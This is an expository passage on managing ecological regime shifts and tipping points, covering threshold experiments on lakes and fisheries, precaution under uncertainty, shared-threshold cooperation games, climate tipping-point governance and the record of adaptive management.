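If people can repair the damage from crossing a threshold, the manager can weigh the cost of repair against the benefits of knowing where the threshold is. In *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014) studied a pollutant that does harm when it exceeds a fixed but unknown level. The manager tries one pollution level after another and pays to reverse the damage whenever a trial exceeds the threshold.

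A simplified version shows how a stopping rule arises. Suppose that each unit of pollution a year earns 1, that 10 units are known to be safe, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 20. Crossing it costs K, after which the manager can return to the last safe level. Each year's income counts for 5 per cent less than the previous year's.

Now consider raising pollution by a small amount h. If this is safe, the manager gains h every year, worth h/0.05 in total. The chance of crossing is h divided by w, the width of the range in which the threshold may lie, so the expected cost is Kh/w. The increase is worthwhile only if

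w > 0.05 × K

| Cost of crossing, K | Width at which testing stops |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 |
| 200 | 10 (testing never starts) |

The manager stops testing before knowing exactly where the threshold is, because further testing would eventually cost more than the knowledge is worth. If future income counted for 10 per cent less each year instead of 5, even a cost of 100 would rule out testing from the start. Groeneveld and colleagues likewise found that a higher discount rate reduces experimentation. They also found that, when crossing the threshold is expensive, the manager should stop at the same point whether there are two decisions to make or an unlimited number.

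A higher repair cost does not always reduce experimentation, measured as the difference between the best pollution level with learning and the best level without it. This is probably because, when the repair cost is low, even a manager who ignores learning will pollute heavily, so the prospect of learning adds little pollution.

The most striking result is that a sensible series of tests may cross the same threshold several times. Suppose that in the simplified problem K is 20 and the threshold is at 11. A manager who plans one test at a time would first try 14.7 and cross it. Knowing that the threshold is between 10 and 14.7, the manager would then try about 12.0 and cross it again. Smaller steps would then lead to a level just under 11. The manager has paid 40 for an extra income of about 1 a year, a poor bargain in this instance. The same strategy would have paid well if the threshold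 had been higher.

All of this depends on K being limited and known. If crossing the threshold permanently ended all the manager's income, the manager would stop testing at about 10.3, having explored almost none of the range. A manager who wrongly believed that repair was possible, at a cost of 20, would have gone straight to 14.7.

### Testing on a few lakes out of many

A manager of many similar systems can risk a few of them for the sake of the rest. Carpenter (2002) examined this in *Ecological Futures* with a simulated fishery. Like the fishery in the previous section, it collapses if there are too few adults to protect the young from smaller fish. Fallen trees in the water also shelter the young, so it takes more adults to prevent a collapse when there are fewer trees.

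He generated two sets of data, each covering 25 lakes for two years. In one set, the number of fish and the amount of habitat varied only a little. In the other, both varied widely, as they would if researchers had deliberately overfished some lakes and removed trees from others. He then fitted two models to each set, one that included habitat and one that ignored it.

The weak tests gave each model a probability of about 50 per cent, so the manager learned nothing about whether habitat mattered. The strong tests gave the model with habitat a probability above 99 per cent. Harvest policies based on the weak tests allowed too much fishing, especially near the threshold, where overfishing is most likely to cause a collapse. Even the strong tests led to some overfishing there. Carpenter left out measurement error, so real managers can expect less precise answers.

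In his 2003 book, Carpenter considered a manager responsible for a whole landscape of lakes. Weak tests can lead the manager to conclude wrongly that no threshold exists, and so to overfishing and collapse in many lakes. Drastic tests damage a few lakes but show roughly where the threshold is. Carpenter argued that refusing to run drastic tests could cause far more damage in total, but that managers should use the results to stay well away from the threshold rather than fish right up to it.

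Suppose a hundred lakes like Bond and Loomis's all have the same threshold, either 0.2 or 0.7, and the manager holds three of them between those levels for two years. The six readings would typically raise belief in the correct threshold from 50 to 99.8 per cent. Testing a single lake would take six years to do as well. If the threshold is 0.2, the three test lakes will have tipped, but the manager can still protect the other 97.

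This works only if results from the tested lakes apply to the others. If each lake's threshold is independently 0.2 or 0.7, testing three lakes reveals almost nothing about any particular one of the rest. A few tests also cannot rule out a rare type. If one lake in ten has a threshold and the rest have none, five lakes chosen at random will include none of the dangerous ones 59 per cent of the time. The manager might then wrongly conclude that lakes of this kind do not tip. Carpenter's book suggests a statistical model in which lakes' thresholds vary around a common average, so that each test gives partial information about the other lakes. It also warns that thresholds may move as habitat changes, in which case researchers would have to repeat the tests.

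The damage must also stay within the test site. A lake is a poor choice if it drains into others or if an introduced fish could spread from it. Somebody also has to permit the damage, and Carpenter acknowledges that drastic experiments often meet political resistance. He also acknowledges that most whole-ecosystem experiments have manipulated only one or two systems. The Michigan lakes in the previous two sections are typical. Other groups may later repeat an important experiment elsewhere, which makes the result more reliable, but this takes years.

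Repeated trials on one system can sometimes substitute for trials on separate systems, if the system recovers each time. Carpenter describes a computer game in which a class of students managed a fishery, playing resort owners, anglers, developers and a management agency. In the first two rounds, many visitors came, the fish stock collapsed and the visitors left. By the third, the students had agreed on more cautious limits and found that brief, careful experiments helped. By the fourth, the swings were modest. The students could learn to manage the lake only because the simulated fishery recovered after each collapse.

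For large and unique ecosystems, Carpenter could suggest only cautious experiments that stay clear of the threshold. He expected these to be better than none, though possibly less informative than riskier ones. His book gives the example of the Atlantic current system that keeps Europe warm. There is no other system like it to experiment on, and he thought it would be unwise to push the current across its threshold even if people could.

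## How cautious should a manager be when the threshold stays unknown?

When testing is too dangerous, or has stopped before reaching the threshold, the manager still has to choose how heavily to use the system. Too much caution gives up income every year to avoid a threshold that may be far away, but using the system too heavily may cross the threshold and end that income for good.

### A single choice

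Suppose a manager decides once how much to take from a resource. Taking x yields x, unless x is above the threshold, in which case the resource collapses and yields nothing. At first the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The manager has since learned from experience that every level up to s is safe, so the threshold lies between s and 1.

If the manager takes more than s, the chance of avoiding collapse is (1 − x)/(1 − s), and the expected yield is

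x(1 − x) / (1 − s)

This is highest at x = 0.5, whatever the value of s, so the best choice is 0.5 if s is below 0.5. If s is 0.5 or more, the best choice is s itself, because going further lowers the expected yield.

With s = 0.3, moving from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the expected yield from 0.30 to 0.36, but brings a 29 per cent risk of collapse. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much harm a collapse does beyond the lost yield. If that harm is c, the best choice becomes (1 − c)/2, or s if that is higher.

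| What collapse leaves the manager with | Best choice when s = 0.3 | Risk of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| A yield of 0.2 | 0.60 | 43% |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 29% |
| A loss of 0.2 | 0.40 | 14% |
| A loss of 0.4 | 0.30 | none |

All four managers know equally little about the threshold, yet one should accept a 43 per cent risk and another should not move at all. The right level of caution also depends on how much is already known to be safe. A manager who knows that everything up to 0.5 is safe should stay at 0.5 even if collapse carries no extra penalty, because that manager has more to lose and less to gain by going further.

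Greater uncertainty about the threshold does not always call for more caution either. Suppose a collapsed system yields nothing, the manager's best guess for the threshold is 0.5, and the uncertainty around that guess varies.

| Where the threshold may lie | Best choice | Risk of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| At 0.5 exactly | 0.50 | none |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 | none |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.33 | none |
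| 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 50% |

While the range is narrow, the manager can avoid all risk by staying below it. Once it is wide, complete safety would mean taking almost nothing, and the manager does better to risk collapse. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) describes a similar result by Brozović and Schlenker, who varied the size of the random shocks to a system. Larger shocks at first justified more precaution, but when the shocks became very large, precaution meant giving up too much for a small reduction in risk. Risking collapse is no longer the better choice if the loss from collapse is large enough. With an extra loss of 0.4, the best choice in the last row falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

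### When the danger returns every year

In the single choice, a level of use that has proved safe stays safe. That is reasonable if the threshold is fixed and nothing disturbs the system. But if storms, droughts or diseases can push the system across the threshold, a manager faces some danger every year even without changing the level of use. Economists describe this danger with a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that a regime shift occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. With a constant hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, the average wait for a shift is 20 years.

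Polasky and his co-authors asked how such a danger should change the management of a fishery. Without any danger, the answer is a standard rule. Leaving one more tonne of fish in the water adds some extra growth each year, while catching it and investing the money earns interest. The manager should fish the stock down until the two returns are equal:

extra growth per tonne = r

Here r is the interest rate, or discount rate. If the stock runs from 0 to 1 and grows by stock × (1 − stock) each year, the extra growth per tonne is 1 − 2 × stock. With r at 5 per cent, the best stock is 0.475.

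The danger can change this rule in four ways, depending on whether the hazard rate varies with the size of the stock, so that the manager can influence it, and whether the shift destroys the stock or leaves the fish alive but growing more slowly. The table applies Polasky and colleagues' rules to an illustrative fishery. Every hazard rate is 5 per cent when the stock is 0.5. In the last column, the shift reduces the largest stock that the water can support from 1 to 0.75.

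| Hazard rate | Best stock if the shift destroys all the fish | Best stock if the shift only slows growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at any stock | 0.450 | 0.475 |
| Falls gently, from 5.5% when the stock is near 0 to 4.5% when it is 1 | 0.462 | 0.478 |
| Falls steeply, from 10% to zero | 0.587 | 0.503 |

A best stock above 0.475 means that the danger makes the manager more cautious, and one below it means the opposite.

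If the hazard is constant and the shift destroys the stock, the manager should fish harder. Fish left in the water may vanish before anyone catches them, so the hazard rate has the same effect as a higher interest rate, and the rule becomes extra growth = r + hazard rate. A forest owner who cannot prevent fires has the same reason to cut timber early.

If the hazard is constant but the fish survive the shift, the manager has no reason to change the target beforehand. After the shift, the manager can adopt a lower target and still catch the surplus fish at the same price. Adopting the lower target earlier would lose income without making the shift any less likely.

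When a larger stock lowers the hazard and the fish would survive the shift, the best response to the danger is always caution. Leaving more fish in the water delays the loss, and there is no need to catch them before the shift kills them. If the shift would destroy the stock, the manager has reason both to leave fish in the water to delay the shift and to catch them before they are lost. The best choice then depends on how strongly the stock affects the hazard. In the table, heavier fishing than usual is still best when the effect is gentle, while the largest stock of all is best when it is steep.

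So a manager should be cautious when caution would reduce the danger, not whenever a danger exists. This rule usefully corrects general appeals for precaution, but it is hard to apply because it depends on how fast the hazard falls as the stock grows. Measuring that directly would require records of how often similar fisheries collapse at different stock sizes, and no such records exist for a unique system.

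The model also simplifies by assuming that the shift is permanent, that the manager learns nothing about the hazard over time, and that each tonne of fish is worth the same however uneven the catch.

### Steady incomes, slow recovery and impatient managers

That last assumption matters because people who live from fishing usually care about a steady income. Economists use the elasticity of intertemporal substitution to measure how readily people will accept lower consumption in one year for higher consumption in another. When it is low, people want to consume much the same amount every year.

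de Zeeuw and He (2017), in *Managing a renewable resource facing the risk of a regime shift*, found that this preference can decide whether caution is justified. After a shift that slows growth, the best stock is smaller than before. A manager who doesn't mind uneven catches will fish down the surplus quickly, so fish are plentiful just after the shift and having saved more of them beforehand is worth little. A manager who wants steady catches will have to cut them, so extra fish are worth more after the shift than before it. The first manager has a reason to fish harder now, and the second has a reason to save. Where a larger stock also lowers the hazard, both have a further reason to save, and if this effect is strong enough even the first manager should be cautious.

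How cautious a manager should be also depends on whether the system can recover. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (To, 2026) assumes that the manager knows exactly where the tipping point is. In its model, a fish stock below that point breeds more slowly but can recover if people catch few enough fish. The paper finds that recovery may not be worthwhile even when it is possible.

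In a simpler example, a healthy fishery earns 1 unit of income a year and a tipped one earns 0.4, closing the tipped fishery for some years would restore it, and income counts for 5 per cent less with each year of delay. The closure is worthwhile only if recovery takes less than about 18 years. In To's model, a more severe shift makes recovery more valuable but also slower, because the remaining fish produce fewer young. If the shift is severe and the stock has fallen far, the best policy is to leave the fishery in its poorer state.

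Hysteresis makes this outcome more likely, because the stock then has to grow well past the level at which it tipped before it can recover. In some versions of the model, the best plan is to fish the stock down to the tipping point and hold it there. A small slip below that level reduces catches temporarily if there is no hysteresis, but with hysteresis the recovery is long or not worth paying for. The model has no random shocks that could cause a slip, but a real fishery has many, so its manager should not aim for the tipping point even if they knew where it was.

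The cod of the north-west Atlantic may be an example of hysteresis. They collapsed in the early 1990s, recovered modestly between 2005 and 2016, and have since levelled off, despite more than three decades of restricted fishing. A lasting change in their environment could also explain this history.

All these calculations assume a patient and consistent manager. *Time-consistent renewable resource management with present bias and regime shifts* (Arvaniti, Krishnamurthy and Crépin, 2023) studies regulators with a present bias, who give special weight to the current year and cannot bind their successors. Suppose such a regulator discounts income by 5 per cent a year and also multiplies all future income by 0.7. A restriction that costs 80 this year and brings in 100 next year does not seem worthwhile, because the 100 counts for only 66.5. The same restriction imposed a year later does seem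 worthwhile, because in today's terms it would cost 53 and bring in 63. The regulator therefore plans to start next year, but next year's regulator makes the same calculation and postpones the restriction again.

In the model by Arvaniti and colleagues, stronger present bias always leads to more extraction. A higher threshold also leads to more extraction, even though it leaves less room for safe use. Present bias may not fully explain the second result, because they also assumed that leaving fish in the water pays off less when the threshold is higher. But present bias alone is a serious practical problem, because a rule that lets each year's official decide how much caution is worthwhile may produce very little caution, even when every official agrees that there should be more.

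### Policies that do not rely on one model

A manager who has to set a catch limit next month will not have a hazard rate to put into these formulas. Managers usually fit several models to past data, pick the one that fits best, and calculate the best policy under that model. But data collected while the system stayed in safe conditions give little reason to pick a model with a threshold, which was also the problem for the manager in the previous section who repeatedly tipped a lake.

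Boettiger, Mangel and Munch (2014), in *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming*, tested an alternative on simulated fish stocks. In their main example, the stock settled near 8 without fishing and died out if it fell below 5. They generated 40 years of data from this example and fitted three ordinary models to the data, two with thresholds and one without. All three fitted well. The model without a threshold scored best on two standard criteria for choosing between models, because it was simpler, and all three scored almost the same on a third. Managing 100 simulated stocks according to the model without a threshold led to consistent overfishing, and the stocks crashed.

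They instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that does not fix the shape of the growth curve in advance. It assumes, roughly, that similar stock sizes this year lead to similar stock sizes next year. Its predictions are precise near stock sizes that appear in the data and become very uncertain further away. They then searched for the harvest policy with the highest expected return, taking all of that uncertainty into account. This policy kept the stock near sizes that managers had already observed. It never drove the stock across the tipping point and earned nearly as much as a policy based on perfect knowledge. It also did well across 96 further sets of simulated data.

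This is good evidence against choosing a single best-fitting model, but the method still relies on assumptions. Far from the data, a Gaussian process's predictions revert to whatever the researchers assumed at the start, which in this case was an expected stock of zero. Some of the policy's caution came from that pessimistic assumption, and a more optimistic one could have led to heavier fishing. Boettiger and colleagues acknowledge that the starting assumptions can matter a great deal.

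Once the stock was small enough to seem doomed, the recommended action was to catch every remaining fish at once. This follows from the goal of maximizing the catch, because fish left to die out add nothing to it. But if the estimate is wrong, the policy destroys a stock that could have recovered.

Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulation which actions earn the most. Their simulated ecosystem faced steadily worsening conditions, which a manager could offset at a cost. They compared the learned policy with a simple rule that exactly cancelled each year's deterioration. Under the simple rule, random shocks eventually tipped most of the 100 simulated ecosystems. The learned policy spent more at first to move the ecosystem further from the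 tipping point, and by about the 200th time step it had overtaken the simple rule. Few ecosystems tipped under the learned policy, and it rescued most of those that did. In three of them, conditions became so bad that it took no further action.

Researchers call this method "model-free" because the program does not need the equations of the system. It still needs a simulator to train on, and here the simulator contained the threshold that the policy was meant to avoid. The result is therefore little help in deciding what to do when nobody knows whether a threshold exists. It also doesn't show that a neural network was necessary. The simple rule left the ecosystem where it started, close to the tipping point, and a rule that first built up a fixed margin from that point might have done about as well as the network.

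### Keeping a margin

A margin has the advantage that people can understand it and check whether a manager is keeping to it. How wide it should be depends on how much the system fluctuates. If L is the distance between the system's usual state and the threshold, and σ is the size of the random shocks, the chance that shocks will carry the system across falls roughly in proportion to

e^(−L²/σ²)

Boettiger and colleagues give this relation in their supplement, though the printed version omits the minus sign. Widening the margin from two to three times the size of the shocks reduces the chance of a shift by a factor of about 150. The first part of a margin therefore provides most of the safety, and a system with shocks twice as large needs a margin twice as wide.

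A manager who doesn't know where the threshold is cannot calculate L, and can only stay some way inside the levels that have been safe so far, which may not remain safe. Scheffer, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Creating a safe operating space for iconic ecosystems*, point out that the safe level of one pressure often depends on the others. A rate of harvest or pollution that an ecosystem can bear today may have to come down as the climate changes. Suppose that the lake in the first section loses its clear state at a loading of 0.61, and that warming lowers this limit by 0.005 a year. A manager who caps loading at 0.55 will have no margin left after 12 years, even though loading has not increased. The same dependence means that managers who cannot stop the warming can make up for it by reducing local pressures.

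Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) warn in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* that trying to make a margin safer by keeping everything inside it as steady as possible can bring collapse closer. Holling suspected this in 1973, but mostly from case histories. Carpenter's team tested the idea in models of a lake, a fishery and a rangeland, each with two stable states. In each model, a manager tried to smooth out fluctuations over a few years by correcting for recent ones.

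The corrections worked in the short run but made slower fluctuations larger. In the lake, variation over periods of less than about six years fell, while variation over longer periods rose, and the lake left its clear state at a lower phosphorus loading. With its fluctuations smoothed, the fish population collapsed under lighter harvesting. On the rangeland, managers kept the grass steady by controlling shrubs, and the grass collapsed at a lower number of cattle. When they allowed more variation from year to year, grass remained plentiful at every number of cattle the researchers tried.

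Slow fluctuations are more dangerous than fast ones because their effects add up. Suppose a system carries over nine-tenths of any disturbance from one year to the next. Five bad years in a row, each with a shock of size 1, move it by 4.1. If bad years alternate with good years whose shocks are equally large, it never moves by more than 1. Smoothing that turns scattered bad years into long runs can therefore push a system across a threshold it would not otherwise have reached.

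For linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, engineers have a theorem that reducing variation at some timescales must increase it at others. Carpenter and colleagues note that there is no equally complete theory for ecosystems with thresholds, so their result rests on three simulations and one way of smoothing. When the simulated manager smoothed the fishery's catch, the average harvest also rose slightly, which partly explains why the fishery collapsed sooner. The paper's warning still matters for adaptive management, because suppressing variation also hides the information that managers learn from and the fluctuations that might warn them.

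In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Embrace the Chaos*, Carpenter compares the problem to building levees along a river. Levees prevent ordinary floods, so people build on the flood plain, and a rare flood that breaks through does far more damage than it would have before the levees were built. The comparison is inexact, because levees do harm mainly by encouraging people to live in danger, rather than by moving an ecological threshold.

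A manager can keep a safety margin without suppressing variation. The manager of the lake can cap the average phosphorus loading well below the suspected limit and let the concentration rise and fall with the weather, instead of correcting every departure from a target. The cap has to leave room for those swings, so it permits less farming than a cap on a perfectly steady lake would. Farmers and fishers also have to live with less predictable years, and Carpenter and his co-authors doubt that managers and the public will readily accept this in return for a benefit that may take decades to appear.

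## What happens when several parties share one threshold?

So far, each lake or fishery has had a single manager. Often, though, several parties add to the pressure and nobody controls the total. Several farms drain into one lake, many countries warm one climate, and competing AI developers may be in a similar position. Each party keeps the whole benefit of its extra use, while a regime shift harms them all. Whether they stop before the threshold depends a good deal on how precisely they know where it is.

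### Why a known threshold helps

Suppose four farms share a lake. Each can discharge up to 20 tonnes of phosphorus and earns 1 unit per tonne. If the lake had no threshold and each tonne did 0.5 units of harm to every farm, a farm would gain 1 unit and lose 0.5 by discharging another tonne, so it would discharge all 20 whatever the others did. Yet each tonne would do 2 units of harm across the four farms for the 1 unit it earned. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma. A farm that relies on the others to hold back but does not hold back itself is free-riding.

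Suppose instead that phosphorus does no harm until the total exceeds 40 tonnes. The lake then tips, which costs each farm 20. Every farmer knows this. The table shows what one farm is left with.

| This farm discharges | The other three discharge 10 each | The other three discharge 20 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | 10 | −10 |
| 20 tonnes | 0 | 0 |

If the others keep to 10, this farm should too, because an eleventh tonne would earn 1 and cost 20. If the others discharge 20, the lake is lost anyway and the farm may as well do the same. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no farm can do better by changing its choice alone. The farms now have to coordinate on the better equilibrium, but once each expects the others to keep to 10, none has a reason to cheat. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, applied this reasoning to countries and concluded that the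 prospect of catastrophe can then be enough to make them keep to a treaty.

### How uncertainty brings back free-riding

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 24 to 56 tonnes, with the average still 40. The farms are completely safe only if each keeps to 6 tonnes. An extra tonne now raises the chance of tipping by only 1 in 32. The farm that discharges it gains 1 and bears an expected loss of 20/32, or about 0.63, while the expected loss to all four farms together is 2.5. The same is true of the next tonne and the one after it. Every farm therefore increases its discharge to 20 tonnes, the lake is certain to tip, and each farm is left with nothing instead of 6.

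If the range is only 36 to 44, an extra tonne raises the chance of tipping by 1 in 8 and costs the farm that discharges it 2.5, so no farm gains by going above 9. The farms can sustain restraint as long as

width of the range ≤ loss from tipping / gain per tonne

which is 20 in this example.

Uncertainty about how bad the shift would be, by contrast, need not stop the farms from cooperating. Suppose the threshold is 40 for certain, but tipping costs each farm either 10 or 30, with equal chances. An eleventh tonne still tips the lake for certain, at an average cost of 20, so a farm that goes by averages will stay at 10. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, summarize earlier experiments, including their own from 2012, that fit this account. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold's location was uncertain but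 was unaffected by uncertainty about the impact.

### Testing the dividing line

In the 2014 experiment, 500 students recruited in Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15, taken if necessary from a separate €20 that nobody could spend on chips. The students first made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions, and then made their real contributions once. Finally, a computerized spinning wheel picked the threshold from the announced range.

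A student who keeps a €1 chip instead of contributing it saves €0.95, because contributing it would have returned €0.05. The third column gives that student's expected loss if the group would otherwise have contributed just enough to be safe.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Expected loss from keeping back one chip | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | €15.00 | 98% |
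| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | €1.50 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | €0.75 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | €0.50 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | €0.15 | 18% |

Theory predicts that behaviour will change at a range of 15.8 chips, and the observed change came between ranges of 10 and 20. When the range was 10 (145 to 155), the other six groups each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. When it was 20 (140 to 160), every group was certain to fail.

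The cost of safety does not explain the failures. When the threshold range was 140 to 160, the group would have been completely safe if every player had contributed 16 chips instead of 15. This would have cost each player a net €0.50, and each would have gone home with €32. If everyone contributed only the cheap chips, each got €20.

When the range was wide, players contributed more than the zero that theory predicts, partly because the first ten chips were cheap. The experiment is strong evidence that the dividing line exists in a game of this kind. It can't show where the line lies for a real threshold, because that depends on real costs and losses, and because countries negotiate for decades instead of choosing once.

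### A warning halfway through

If narrowing the range can restore cooperation, early warning signals might help a group even though they are often unreliable guides for a single manager. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), with 240 people in groups of six. Each player received $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every player lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

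Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before round 6, ten of these thirty groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten learned that it was between $108 and $132. The wider warning didn't help. The narrower one increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably so.

The narrow warning came early enough for the groups to act on it. Six players could contribute up to $120 in the last five rounds, so a group with only $12 at the halfway point could still reach $132. But the players may not have trusted one another enough. Hurlstone and colleagues had expected that early uncertainty might lower cooperation so much that a group would struggle to recover. A group may therefore need a warning earlier than a single manager would, because its members also need time to start trusting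 one another.

Other arrangements can help groups coordinate, at least when they know the threshold. In an earlier game that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software made three poor players contribute the maximum for three rounds and three rich players contribute nothing. When the players were free to choose afterwards, the rich still contributed much less than the poor. Letting everyone announce their intentions made catastrophe much less likely, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference. In another game, setting an intermediate target halfway through the game modestly improved the chance of reaching the final one.

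### When the threat of a shift helps

In these games the players had to pay to reach safety, whereas people who share a fish stock often start out safe and lose that safety by taking too much. In a laboratory experiment at Stockholm University, 41 groups, mostly of four people, each harvested from a stock of 50 units, with each unit worth 5 Swedish kronor. For 21 groups, growth slowed gradually as the stock fell. For the other 20, growth dropped from 7 units a period to 1 once the stock fell below 20, and recovered only when the stock was back at 25. Group members could talk face to face at any time, and none of them knew when the game would end.

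Groups facing the abrupt drop overharvested less, earned more and were better at reaching agreements. In theory, groups that made and kept agreements should have done equally well under both conditions, because the best harvest was the same and never took the stock below 20. But among these groups, those facing the threshold earned 85 to 87 per cent of the maximum, compared with 66 to 69 per cent for the others. The researchers think the threat gave people a reason to start talking seriously, and that talking helped them both to commit and to understand the resource.

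*Avoiding catastrophic collapse in small-scale fisheries through inefficient cooperation* (2022) extended this work to small-scale fishers in Thailand. In its experiment, groups facing a possible abrupt drop in regrowth were more likely to form cooperative agreements.

The Stockholm result conflicts with the threshold games less than it first appears, because its players had the favourable case: they knew exactly where the threshold was and saw the size of the stock after every harvest. The experiment also showed that a threshold can change how people deal with one another as well as what they stand to gain.

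*Threatening thresholds* (Diekert, 2017) is a more direct challenge, because in its model users can keep limiting their use even when nobody knows where the threshold is. Several users draw on a freshwater reservoir that refills every year. If their total use in any year exceeds a fixed threshold, salt water enters and permanently ruins the reservoir. They know their present use is safe, because it has not yet caused a shift.

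Even when the parties know the threshold, restraint can last only if the threshold is high enough. Suppose four equal users share a reservoir of 100 units, and income counts for 5 per cent less with each year of delay. If they can safely take a total of T units a year, an equal share of it forever is worth 5T to each user. A user who empties the reservoir while the others take only their shares gets 100 − 0.75T, once. Restraint can therefore last only if T is above about 17, although conserving the reservoir is better for the four together whenever T is above 5.

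Now suppose the users know only that a total of 20 is safe and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 100. In the more cautious of the model's two equilibria, they raise their use once and then, if the reservoir survives, stay at the new level. Splitting the increase into smaller steps would not reduce the total risk and would delay the income. The table applies Diekert's equations to this case.

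| Users | Total use after the increase | Risk of ruining the reservoir | Safe level at which they would not expand at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 40% | 51 |
| 4 | 58 | 48% | 55 |
| 10 | 71 | 64% | 60 |
| 20 | 92 | 90% | 67 |

A larger group of users takes a greater risk, because each user keeps the extra water from the first year and bears only a share of the later loss. But if a total of 70 is already known to be safe, even twenty users can keep to it without a treaty, although the threshold may be anywhere from 70 to 100. Like the single manager in the previous section, they have too much to lose by taking more. Diekert therefore argues that the sharp distinction between known and unknown thresholds comes from models in which people choose only once.

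Restraint is possible in his model but never guaranteed, because emptying the reservoir at once is also always an equilibrium. Nobody gains by saving water that the others are about to take. He cites a laboratory experiment in which participants failed to settle on the cautious outcome even though it was available, but he notes that they may not have been able to communicate.

The model also assumes that present use is safe, so users of the reservoir can avoid all further risk by carrying on as they are. Countries cannot do this with the climate, because carbon dioxide accumulates and steady emissions keep adding to the warming. They have to pay to reach safety, as the students in Magdeburg did, so Barrett and Dannenberg's game is closer to their situation.

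### What this means for the Earth's tipping points

The Global Tipping Points Report 2025, published by the University of Exeter, proposes how governments should deal with thresholds of this kind in ice sheets, forests and ocean currents. Its governance section, *Governance of Earth system tipping points* (Milkoreit, Willcock and co-authors, 2025), makes prevention the main aim. It calls for governments to keep peak warming as close to 1.5 degrees Celsius as possible and return below that level quickly, by making the heaviest emission cuts in this decade and the next and rapidly expanding the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Countries would include tipping risks in their national pledges under the Paris Agreement, and the agreement's Global Stocktake, which reviews collective progress, would assess whether those risks were falling.

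They argue that uncertainty about a threshold strengthens the case for precaution. This is often right for the world as a whole, as it was for the four farms, which would have done best together at the bottom of the range. But the same uncertainty weakens each country's own reason to act, and the experiments suggest that this can decide the outcome. The ranges are also wide. Milkoreit and Willcock put the threshold for the Amazon at between 2 and 6 degrees of warming, and they doubt that anyone could reliably detect an approaching collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation in time to prevent it. Better measurement alone is therefore unlikely to bring countries to the favourable side of the dividing line soon.

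Pledges and reviews look weak. When the range of possible thresholds was widest, only 18 per cent of Barrett and Dannenberg's players contributed as much as they had pledged, even though everyone would see whether they had. But Hurlstone and colleagues report that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing none, so drawing attention to tipping points may help. Partial effort also has some value if different parts of the climate tip at different temperatures, unlike in a game with a single threshold.

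Because global agreement is difficult at present, Milkoreit and Willcock suggest that smaller coalitions go ahead, for instance by investing in electric vehicles and renewable energy, which lowers the cost for everyone else. Their reasons are mainly political, but the theory supports this proposal more than the others. In the farm example, halving what a farm gives up by withholding a tonne doubles the widest range at which restraint is stable, from 20 to 40. The four farms that ruined their lake when the range was 32 wide would then have a reason to protect it.

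Barrett and Dannenberg conclude instead that a treaty has to deter countries when the threshold is too uncertain to do so. Their example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Milkoreit and Willcock acknowledge that international law lacks effective ways to enforce states' climate obligations.

They also call for a moratorium on deploying or running large experiments with solar radiation modification, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The threshold games offer little guidance here. Their players fail because too few contribute, whereas one country acting alone might alter the climate for all the others.

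## How has adaptive management fared in practice?

Groups often cross a shared threshold even when all their members would gain by avoiding it. Adaptive management requires an agreement that is harder to reach, because someone has to accept losses now for information that will mostly help later managers. Most adaptive management plans have never been carried out in the field. A few have lasted for decades, and comparing them with the failures helps show what the method needs.

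### How many plans become experiments

*Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts that Walters had taken part in over twenty years. Seven led to large experiments, only two of which had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, nobody could find an experiment that seemed practical. The remaining 16 either ended without a visible product or turned into apparently endless model refinement.

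These plans failed even though Walters, who had helped invent the method, was involved. But 25 cases from one person's career are a small sample. For *Adaptive management of biological systems*, Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) searched the scientific literature up to October 2011.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles in relevant fields that mention adaptive management | 1,336 |
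| Articles that strongly emphasize it | 316 |
| Articles that claim to carry it out | 61 |
| Separate projects in those articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that compared their results with an explicit model | 13 |

Westgate and his co-authors checked the remaining 13 projects against six criteria, including comparing at least two options, monitoring regularly and changing management in response. Four projects met all six. Most of the 13 had lasted ten years or less, which is a short time in the life of a forest or a long-lived animal.

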